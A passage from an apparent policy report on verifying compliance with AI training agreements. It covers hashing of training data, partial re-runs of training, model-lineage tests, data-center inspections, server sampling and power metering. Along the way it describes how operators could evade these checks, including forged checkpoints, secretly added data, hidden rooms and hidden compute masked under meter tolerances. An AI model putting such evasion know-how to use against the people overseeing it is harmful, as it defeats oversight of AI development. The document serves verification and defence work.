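The summary is mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whether a developer used their material. It is too coarse for an inspector. Site A's developer could leave out 20 trillion of its 33.3 trillion tokens and still tick the same box. A small website with detailed laboratory protocols would probably fall outside the top 10%.

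The form is more useful because it also covers the model's design, training process and computing, as well as evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the released weights. But neither document requires hashes of the training data or the intermediate checkpoints, so a developer could later change its account of them without leaving a trace. Both duties apply only once a model goes on the EU market, which is too late to object to the training and leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

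### Hashes and Merkle trees

A developer can commit to the contents of its dataset before training, without showing them to anyone, by running the dataset through a hash function. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

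With 100,000 files, the developer would not want to deposit 100,000 codes. It can combine them into one using a Merkle tree. With just four files, A to D, this works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each file.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins these two new hashes and hashes them again. The result is the root.
4. It deposits the root with the verifying body before training starts.
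5. Later, an inspector picks C at random. The developer hands over C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B.
6. The inspector hashes C and repeats the remaining steps. If the result matches the root, C is the file the developer committed to.

For Site A's 100,000 files, the developer would hand over each chosen file with 17 hashes, which total 544 bytes. The inspector would not see the other files. An inspector who opened 300 files at random would have about a 95% chance of finding forbidden material if 1% of the files contained it, but would almost certainly miss it if only one file did.

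*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses the same order of events, but the verifier has the random selection opened in a secure environment.

A matching root proves that the file has not changed since the deposit, but not that the developer trained on it. The developer could commit to a harmless dataset and train on a different one, or on both. It could also deposit several roots and later choose the most convenient, so the verifying body should accept only one per run.

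In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that a developer commit to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's design together, and publish hashes of intermediate results during training. They warn that this isn't enough if the developer produces every commitment itself, because it could invent a consistent set of records for a computation that never took place. So they add an outside witness that records the traffic between servers.

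### Re-running part of the training

The most direct way to check that a model was trained on a given dataset is to repeat some of the training. In 2021 researchers proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training takes.

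Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to AI agreements in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which sketched a framework for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. The paper defined the problem of proving a complete training record but did not solve it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested proof-of-learning for a public data trust, partly to catch developers who trained on a private dataset before training on the trust's data.

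*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out a fuller protocol called proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps even one file, the order no longer matches the dataset's hash. Generating the weights and order this way also stops a developer from choosing data or an order that would push the weights toward a model it had already trained in secret.

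A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. In the protocol's least compute-intensive test, inspectors sample each segment of the data and check that the advantage peaks at the checkpoint that follows that segment in the declared training order. They also look for unusually large changes in the weights, and re-run training on the segments that look suspicious.

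Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They simulated several kinds of cheating:

- **Joining two runs.** The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
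- **Inventing checkpoints.** Checkpoints calculated as averages between two real ones failed the memory test.
- **Leaving data out.** The memory test showed a difference even when the developer skipped 5% of a segment.
- **Adding secret data.** The memory test found nothing, because inspectors can't test a model on text they don't know about. Re-running the segment did reveal the addition, even when it was only 5% extra computer code.

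The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting the re-runs. The main weakness is in detecting secret data, because inspectors have to re-run a segment that contains it. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. They also offer no proof of how often the protocol would fail. The protocol does not work for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model generates it, and this gap is larger now than it was in 2023.

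### How many segments to re-run

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) provide the error rates that the earlier work lacked, though for tiny models. They trained three types of neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters in 2,700 runs. Some runs were honest, and in the others they reversed some of the weight updates, used mislabeled data, or faked the training. A verifier trained a reference model, compared statistics from the two runs, and re-ran randomly chosen segments.

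The method wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that were correct, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 out of 1. Most of this accuracy came from the re-runs. The statistics could reveal reversed adjustments, since reversing a tenth of them leaves only 64% of the consistent signal. But none of the statistical detectors could distinguish an honest run from a fake one that copied genuine statistics.

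If a share *s* of the segments is fake and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one fake segment, the verifier has to re-run 29 segments if 10% are fake and 299 if 1% are. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, which is encouraging for large models. They do assume that the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will check, so Nguyen and colleagues choose the segments using a random number generated only after the developer has committed to the checkpoints.

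At Site A, the cost would depend mostly on the time between checkpoints. With a checkpoint every hour, the 58-day run has 1,392 segments. Re-running 29 of them would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the largest training run the MIRI draft allows, and cost about $3.6 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. With a checkpoint every minute, re-running 29 segments would cost only about $60,000. But each checkpoint of a model with 500 billion parameters takes around 7 terabytes, including the records the training software needs to resume, so saving one every minute for 58 days would fill nearly 600,000 terabytes.

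There are two ways around this. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a batch of checkpoints, learns which segments the verifier wants and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. If Site A did this daily, it would need to store about 10,000 terabytes at a time, plus the chosen segments. Inspectors would have to keep the total number of draws secret, because a developer who knew there would be exactly 29 could cheat after the last one without being caught. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead re-run a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. Inspectors would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the process until a segment was short enough for them to re-run themselves.

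The SciCheck experiments took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation in total as training the model once, mainly because the verifier trained its own reference model. Nobody could train a reference model for a run at Site A's scale. The re-runs alone took under 1.5 seconds per submission, so a treaty body would probably keep the re-runs and drop the reference model.

Re-running segments of training can't catch everything. Baker and colleagues list data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart write that re-runs also need a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets, which they call "a tall order".

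### When an honest re-run gives a different result

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In one common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer first adds −65,504 and 1, the result rounds back to −65,504, and then adding 65,504 gives 0.

AI chips add up enormous numbers of products, and different chips add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a sum of four products that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. These differences build up over a training run. An inspector who re-runs a minute of Site A's training on 1,000 chips instead of 50,000 would probably also get slightly different weights, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

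The simplest solution is to tolerate small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that when a verifier recomputed parts of a fine-tuning run, the errors stayed small but grew with the length of the recomputed segment. This is another reason to prefer short segments. But Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious company could hide harmful changes within the tolerance.

Developers could instead force their chips to calculate in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. They estimate that their full scheme, which they have not built, would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. For one common way of splitting a model across chips, the existing fixed-order settings reduce network speed by 64 to 89%. The scheme also does not cover reinforcement learning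 or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

Badash and colleagues imitate the developer's chips in software, without changing the chips themselves. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add numbers, then wrote software that does the same on an ordinary processor. In every test, it exactly reproduced the chips' results for large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training. Inspectors would not need to own the same chips, which Choi and colleagues had seen as an expensive requirement of their protocol. But ordinary processors are far slower, so this method would suit small samples. An agreement with China would also need equivalent software for Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

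If the two sides still disagree about a run, they can look for the first step where their results differ. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, the auditor repeats the whole training run and finds this step by binary search, comparing hashes of the weights with the developer's. For a run of 18,000 steps, 15 comparisons are enough. Repeating the whole run takes too much compute for routine checks on large models.

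### Testing whether one model descends from another

Inspectors can also test a lineage record by comparing the finished models, without repeating any training. Three studies from 2025 do this with different kinds of access.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights to check whether they share an ancestor. A neural network contains thousands of interchangeable units, whose positions depend on the random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. For each unit in one model, the test finds the most similar unit in the other. If the matching units are in the same positions, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. In unrelated models, the positions match only by chance.

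The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. A developer could defeat this version of the test by shuffling a model's units, which doesn't affect how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first lines the units up again. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the first version, it doesn't give an exact probability of error, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in the experiments.

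*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the suspected descendant's answers and the parent's training data in its original order. Recent training text leaves a stronger trace in a model than older text, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. If the suspected model assigns higher probability to the parent's later training text than to the earlier text, it probably descends from the parent. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. A developer that had fixed its data order in advance, as proof-of-training-data requires, would already have the record this test needs.

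The test from Nikolić and colleagues requires the least access. It compares the next word that the suspected parent, the suspected child and several unrelated models predict for the same prompts. On over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the parent-child links it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the links that existed. These rates might be good enough for a company enforcing a license, but a treaty body would need stronger evidence before accusing a state. The researchers also didn't test it against a developer trying to hide a model's origin. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant, which makes any test that relies on similar outputs risky.

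Comparing weights would probably reveal that Merged descends from Base, but it would not connect Small to Merged. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a model that learned only from another's outputs as independent. To detect distillation, inspectors would have to rely on the dataset record and look for signs that the text was being generated. Generating 2 trillion tokens with Merged would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly eight times the computing needed to train Small. That would occupy all of Site A for more than a day, so it should show up in the site's records. But a developer could generate the text at an undeclared site, or need far less of it. DeepSeek's 800,000 answers come to about 4 billion tokens at the same assumed length, which a large AI service could easily produce among its ordinary answers to customers.

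## Checking the building and counting the chips

Re-running a training segment or comparing two models' weights can test only the work that inspectors know about. If Site A had an undeclared sixth hall, the developer could generate Small's training text there, and the records of the other five halls would look normal. Inspectors therefore also have to check the building and count the chips. A team sent to Site A would have to borrow methods from the IAEA, from proposals for American export inspections and from analysts who study data centers by satellite.

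### Before the first visit

The team would start with satellite images, which can expose a gross error in the declaration before anyone travels to the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a substation. Analysts then use the cooling equipment to estimate how much hardware is inside.

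1. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each one. Images that show details of 30 cm or less help with the fans.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it takes up. Epoch derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. This gives the IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw.
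4. They divide the IT power by the power needed for each chip, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.

Epoch checked one estimate against a permit for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch's model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these details. The permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW of cooling by standard conversions.

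The estimates are usually less exact than that. Where Epoch could check its model against other figures, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures, but Epoch had partly tuned the model on the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model gave 70 MW for Site A, exactly what the declaration implies, that range would be 50 to 98 MW, or about 36,000 to 70,000 H100s. An extra hall of 10,000 chips would fit easily within it.

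Mistakes about the type of equipment can be larger. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kW for each, compared with 1.4 kW at Site A. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could therefore get the number of H100-equivalents wrong by half, even with a perfect estimate of the power. Inspectors would also need training in reading the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read them.

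An owner could also put a roof over the cooling yard, so an agreement should probably forbid concealment. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found seven such bans in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. All seven were in treaties between two parties.

Documents can narrow the range. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 MW for each building, and settled on 147 MW. At Site A, the team would ask for the planning permit, the application for a grid connection and the air-quality permit. The blueprints in the permits should match the declared site plan, and the air-quality permit should list 30 generators of 3 MW each. Their combined 90 MW is close to the site's declared full load of 88 MW, as expected if the operator wants to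 run the whole site during a power cut. Epoch warns that some of the largest sites have much less backup power relative to their load, and that companies change their plans after they get a permit, so a mismatch would only be a reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

The last documents to check are the suppliers' records. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, compare the invoice, the purchase order, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers around the world. A treaty body would have a further problem if Site A were in the United States and used Nvidia chips, because the operator,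 the manufacturer and the customs service would all answer to the government that the inspectors are checking. Records are better evidence when the chips come from the other side, as they do when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia.

### Visits during construction

As at Rokkasho, inspectors should see some parts of Site A before later work hides them. Four stages would be worth a visit.

| Stage | What the team checks | What hides it later |
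|---|---|---|
| Excavation | Depth, basements, tunnels to other buildings | The concrete floor |
| Open trenches | Number, size and destination of cable ducts and water pipes | Soil and paving |
| Electrical rooms before power-on | Each cable from the substation to a hall; transformer sizes | Closed panels that nobody can safely open under load |
| Pressure test of the cooling loops | The route of each pipe; capped branches that lead nowhere | Insulation, ceilings and raised floors |

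The ducts and pipes are at least as important as the rooms. An owner can call a spare room a storeroom, but a storeroom doesn't need a cable that can carry several megawatts or a connection to the chilled-water loop. Inspectors who trace every cable and pipe while the trenches are open will know which rooms could ever hold a cluster. They should photograph the routes and mark them on the declared plan, because the next inspectors may not have seen them.

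A team would have little time for all this. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch's full range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. If inspectors visited about every three months, as the IAEA did at first at Rokkasho, they could easily miss a trench that contractors dig and fill within a month.

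It would be better to tie the visits to stages of construction than to fixed dates, because construction schedules slip. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. The operator would have to give notice before it pours a floor or fills a trench. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, so the team can tell if the notice is late.

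None of this helps with a converted building, such as the former factory xAI uses in Memphis, where the foundations were already in place. Inspectors there could ask for the original drawings and look for new trenches, but they would have to rely mostly on measurements taken inside.

### Looking for hidden rooms

Once Site A is complete, the team would walk through it with the declared plan, entering and measuring every room. A laser scanner like the one at Rokkasho would make this quicker and leave a record for later visits. The team would then compare the inside measurements with the outside ones. Suppose a hall measures 100 by 40 meters on the outside, or 4,000 square meters. If its rooms add up to 3,650 square meters and its walls, columns and shafts to 210, then 140 square meters are unaccounted for.

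The missing 140 square meters are only 3.5% of the floor, but they could hold the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. At 2.5 square meters per rack, including the aisles, 56 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system would fit. Each rack contains 72 chips, and each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The racks would also need nearly 7 MW of power, plus cooling, so the team would look for a breaker with no declared purpose, a pipe that disappears into a wall, or a room declared as storage that has its own cooling unit.

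Baker and colleagues suggest checks of this kind, modeled on the IAEA's design information verification, to make sure that nobody builds an AI data center with hidden rooms for an undeclared cluster. But they list these checks among 15 supplementary methods that they consider narrow in scope or clearly possible to circumvent, even if inspectors do them well. A thorough inspection of the building at Site A can probably rule out thousands of hidden chips but not a few dozen. Three servers, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's trigger, draw about 30 kW and could fit in a broom cupboard.

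Baker and his co-authors still see some value in methods that a determined owner could evade, because evading them involves more people. The owner of a hidden hall would need an architect, electricians and pipe fitters to keep quiet, and any of them could talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service.

### From the delivery records to the racks

The team can now count the hardware, starting with a balance like the IAEA's but in whole chips. Suppose suppliers' records show 50,600 H100s delivered to Site A, and the operator has returned 350 faulty ones. The site should then hold 50,250. The declaration lists 50,000 in the servers, so the team should find 250 in the spares store. If it finds only 180, the operator has to explain where the other 70 are.

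Next, the inspectors count the racks in all five halls, which should come to 3,125, and check that each holds two servers. This takes a day or two and requires no tools. But from the aisle, a server looks much the same whether it contains H100s, faster chips or nothing at all. The inspectors have to open the servers to find out, and Site A has 6,250 of them.

### How many servers to open

Nuclear inspectors can't measure every fuel rod either. The IAEA (1982) published a formula for the size of the sample in its safeguards technical manual:

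n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- *N* is the number of items on the list, here 6,250 servers.
- *d* is the number of wrong items that inspectors want to be able to catch.
- *β* is the chance they accept of missing every one of them.
- *n* is the number of items they have to check.

If the team opens *n* of the *N* servers at random, it misses any particular wrong server with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all *d* wrong servers with probability about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting the second probability equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

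A server counts as wrong if it is missing, doesn't work or contains chips other than those on the list. Suppose the team wants a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong server if 1% of them, or 63, are wrong. Then *β* is 0.05, and

n = 6,250 × (1 − 0.05^(1/63)) ≈ 290.2.

The manual always rounds up, so the team opens 291. The formula is a conservative approximation, and a more precise version in the same manual gives 289. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that, for all cases that matter in safeguards, an exact calculation needs the same number of samples or up to three fewer.

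The work grows quickly as the team tries to catch smaller violations:

| Share of servers wrong | Wrong servers | Servers to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 625 | 30 |
| 5% | 313 | 60 |
| 1% | 63 | 291 |
| 0.5% | 32 | 559 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 2,177 |
| One server | 1 | 5,938 |

A round percentage is a poor way to choose *d*, though. The IAEA divides the amount of missing material it wants to be able to detect by the amount in one item. The manual's example is a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium. To detect the loss of 1,500 kg, inspectors must be able to detect a loss of 75 items, so they check 470.

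An AI agreement could do the same with computing capacity. If the operator secretly replaced H100s with chips twice as fast, each altered server would hide eight extra H100-equivalents. Hiding 1,000 H100-equivalents would take 125 altered servers, and the team would need to open only 149 servers to detect the change. To detect three altered servers, just enough to exceed the MIRI draft's trigger, it would have to open 3,948, or nearly two-thirds of the site's servers.

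Spreading the wrong servers around doesn't help the operator much. The IAEA's manual gives the example of a plant with seven groups of items, and calculates the sample for each group as if all of a 1,500 kg loss were in that group. For three different ways of dividing the loss among the groups, inspectors are quite likely to miss the part in any single group, but the chance that they miss all of it is between 4.3% and 4.9%. The same should hold for a country with ten declared data centers, as long as the team uses the same *d* at each.

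The team should draw its sample after it arrives, so the operator can't prepare those servers in advance. If each server takes two inspectors 15 minutes, three pairs can open 291 in about three days. The 2,328 chips in them rent for about $6,000 an hour, but the inspection could cost much more if a training run is using all of Site A, because one missing server can stop the whole job. The operator and the team would probably agree to inspect the sample during maintenance or just after the training software saves a checkpoint.

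A sample drawn from the operator's list can never include a server that isn't on the list. So the team should also pick some positions on the floor at random, open whatever is there, and check whether it is on the list.

Finding one wrong server doesn't prove that anyone cheated. If Site A's staff had made 12 clerical mistakes among 6,250 entries, a sample of 291 would include at least one of them on 44% of visits. The team would need a procedure for these cases, such as giving the operator a day to explain and then drawing a second, larger sample.

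### What a serial number proves

Inspectors who open a server read the serial numbers and compare them with the list. Scher and Thiergart also propose using unique identifiers to check that the right chips are present. But a number printed on a label is weak evidence of which chip is underneath.

A 2026 case shows how a fraud might work. US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the real servers had already gone to China when the men allegedly set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men also allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies to send inspectors the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany them before the visit.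 They also want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and look for signs that somebody has replaced a label.

Attestation is a stronger check. Each modern AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use when switched on to answer a challenge that no other chip can answer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen and confirming them with attestation. Inspectors would have to disconnect the server from outside networks before attestation, because otherwise a genuine chip in another building might supply the answer. They would also have to trust the company that made the keys, which for Chinese inspectors at Site A would be Nvidia. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of relying on features built into chips.

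Even a perfect answer shows only that a particular chip is in a particular server on the day of the visit. It doesn't show where the chip was last month, what it computed, or whether somebody has modified it. Scher and Thiergart think modifications would be easy to check for only if the manufacturer had made the chip tamper-evident. Inspectors could take a few chips to a laboratory and destroy them to see what is inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary physical inspection as possible now, but it cites a judgment that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes such destructive tests and visits at short notice, is not yet feasible.

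Avellar and Grunewald also describe a way to check chips without traveling. An authority picks serial numbers at random from a register and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. An owner whose chips are on another continent would struggle to meet the deadline. They argue that removing chips for these checks adds little to the swaps that data centers already make. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

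At that rate, Site A would replace about 225 chips a year. But it would have to send in 299 to give the same 95% chance of exposing a 1% fraud, so at a single large site the requests would more than double the number of swaps. The requests would also show only that the owner can get the chips quickly, not that it keeps them at Site A. This is enough for export controls, which mainly concern which country the chips are in, but less useful for checking a declaration about one building.

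### The signed report

At the end of the visit the team writes its report. For export inspections, Avellar and Grunewald propose a report that lists the number of chips checked and their serial numbers, any discrepancies, the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and any recommendation for further review or enforcement. Photographs with the time and place embedded go into a database together with screenshots of the inventory. At Site A the report would also need to list the rooms the team measured, the cables and pipes it traced, and anything it asked to see but couldn't.

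If all 291 servers match the list, the team can report that it opened 291 servers chosen at random and found nothing wrong, and that if 63 or more of the site's servers had been wrong, it would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. It can't conclude from this result alone that there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1% of the site's servers are wrong, because that probability also depends on how likely the operator was to cheat in the first place.

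### When to come back

The report starts to go out of date as soon as the team leaves. Large cloud companies typically depreciate their servers over five or six years. If Site A replaced its servers evenly over six years, it would replace about 20 a week, and after just over three weeks it would have replaced more than the 63 the sample could catch. In practice, a company is more likely to refit a whole hall at once. Growth can be faster than replacement. Epoch expects the Huawei site to go from 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 141,000 in early 2028, an average of about 4,000 a month.

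The operator would declare most of these changes in its regular updates, so the team wouldn't have to start again each time. It could check the new servers as a separate group and take a smaller sample of the old ones. How often the team needs to visit depends on the undeclared changes. Suppose the operator secretly installs faster chips for a 58-day training run and then removes them. One visit a year on a random day has a 16% chance of falling during the run. With one random visit each quarter, the chance that at least one falls during the run is 54 to 64%, depending on whether the run falls within one quarter or spans two. With one random visit each month, at least one would almost certainly fall during the run.

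Short notice matters as much as frequency, because a crew could remove 63 servers in a day. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary safeguards agreement, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before a visit. If they are already at a site to verify its design or carry out an inspection, they can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice. That rule would suit a data center well, because a team that came to open servers in hall 2 could ask to see hall 5 the same day.

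Between visits, cameras could watch the doors and loading bays. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, and Avellar and Grunewald mention a technique from nuclear monitoring that combines cameras with laser scanners to form a virtual curtain around guarded items. Inspectors could also direct a live video tour, in which the site's staff carry the camera and open the racks the inspectors choose. Because software can now fake video in real time, Avellar and Grunewald would have the inspectors ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as hold up a code.

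They also describe a way to check a chip's location continuously. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close. Nvidia is developing such a system, but someone with very fast private cables or control of the trusted server could still fake a chip's location.

Frequent visits would need a large staff. If a team of eight spent a week at Site A every month, the visits would take 96 person-weeks a year, or the time of about two full-time inspectors before counting travel and desk work. A hundred such sites would need over 200 inspectors with monthly visits, or about 70 with quarterly ones. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 international staff to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA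 carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of just over two each.

Inspectors could instead live at the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Resident inspectors at data centers would stop anyone from secretly swapping servers between visits, but at 30 per site, a hundred data centers would need 3,000 inspectors. The arrangement might make sense for the ten largest.

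Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that in treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Treaties with many members use an international organization's inspectors about ten times as often as two-state treaties do, and these inspectors rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. For AI, the researchers propose a new organization that would continuously monitor sources such as power-grid and chip-export data, and send inspectors both to investigate anomalies and to make routine visits to the most important sites.

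They expect it to have trouble hiring. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This is probably a smaller problem for counting chips than for reading training code, because a good data-center technician can open a server and recognize what is inside.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose that certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state that suspects another can demand a special inspection, but states tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. With automatic triggers, an unexplained row of new cooling units at Site A could lead to an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

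## Checking power draw and networking

Inspectors can open servers only while they are at a site, but their instruments can record its power draw and network traffic all year. A site's power draw limits how many chips can be running, and its network limits how many of them can work on one job.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage. A substation lowers the voltage, and cables carry the power to each hall through more transformers and batteries that cover short interruptions. Distribution units split the power among the racks. Inside each server, power supplies convert it to direct current, and regulators beside the chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Each step loses a little energy as heat. A separate branch powers the cooling system's pumps, fans and chillers.

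The balance for the whole site is

metered power = (servers + network + storage) × PUE.

At full load, Site A should draw (64 MW + 6 MW) × 1.25 ≈ 88 MW. If the substation meter showed 95 MW, the site would have either more hardware or less efficient cooling than its operator declared. A reading below 88 MW is harder to interpret. Site A might draw 75 MW because customers sent few requests that day, or because 10,000 declared chips were idle while 2,500 undeclared ones were working. The balance is therefore a much tighter check when the declared chips are busy.

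Suppose the meter may be wrong by 2%. At Site A that is about 1.76 MW, enough for around 1,000 extra H100s and their cooling. In 90 days at 40% utilization, they could perform

1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 3% of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so an inspector enforcing that threshold could ignore it. But it is three times the largest run the MIRI draft allows.

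Random errors in a meter average out over weeks, but a calibration error does not. The PUE may be a bigger problem than either, because it changes with the weather and the load. If Site A's true PUE were 1.20, the declared equipment would need only 84 MW, and the remaining 3.5 MW could run about 2,000 hidden chips. Inspectors can avoid this problem by metering the supply to the halls after the branch for cooling, where the expected figure is 70 MW whatever the PUE. They would also need meters on the backup generators, whose power bypasses the substation.

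### What a perfect meter would miss

A meter measures energy, and the energy needed for one operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide from an error-free meter. They measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on the A100, Nvidia's data-center chip before the H100, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers switch more transistors than others; multiplying by zero takes the least energy.

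An operator could exploit this by running its declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saved on something else. The total would still look like an honest run on more expensive numbers. The energy budget for hidden work is then

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in their energy cost + spread in idle energy) ÷ energy cost of one hidden operation.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. A fully occupied chip has no time for it, and a nearly idle chip has little declared work to conceal it. In the worst case, declared work used 42% of the chip's capacity, and hidden work could equal 116% of that capacity. The hidden work can exceed 100% because it uses the faster 8-bit format, while the declared work uses 16-bit numbers.

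That figure is an upper bound that real schedules may never reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that consumed the same total energy, with only one job in each pair doing hidden work. That hidden work was equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors can lower the bound from 116% to 34% by re-running the declared work and measuring how much energy it uses. To do this, they must know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and nobody yet has a practical way to find that out without trusting the operator. The bound falls to 7.1% if inspectors also assume that the hidden work resembles the two parts of a language model that the researchers measured, and to 5.9% if they also rule out the low power draw of a cold, unused chip.

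If the 5.9% figure also applied to Site A's H100s, an operator could hide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than 20 times the MIRI draft's limit. This is a rough extrapolation, since the experiments used single A100s and the chips' own energy counters. Still, it suggests that power meters are much better at detecting extra chips than extra jobs on declared chips.

### The rhythm of a training run

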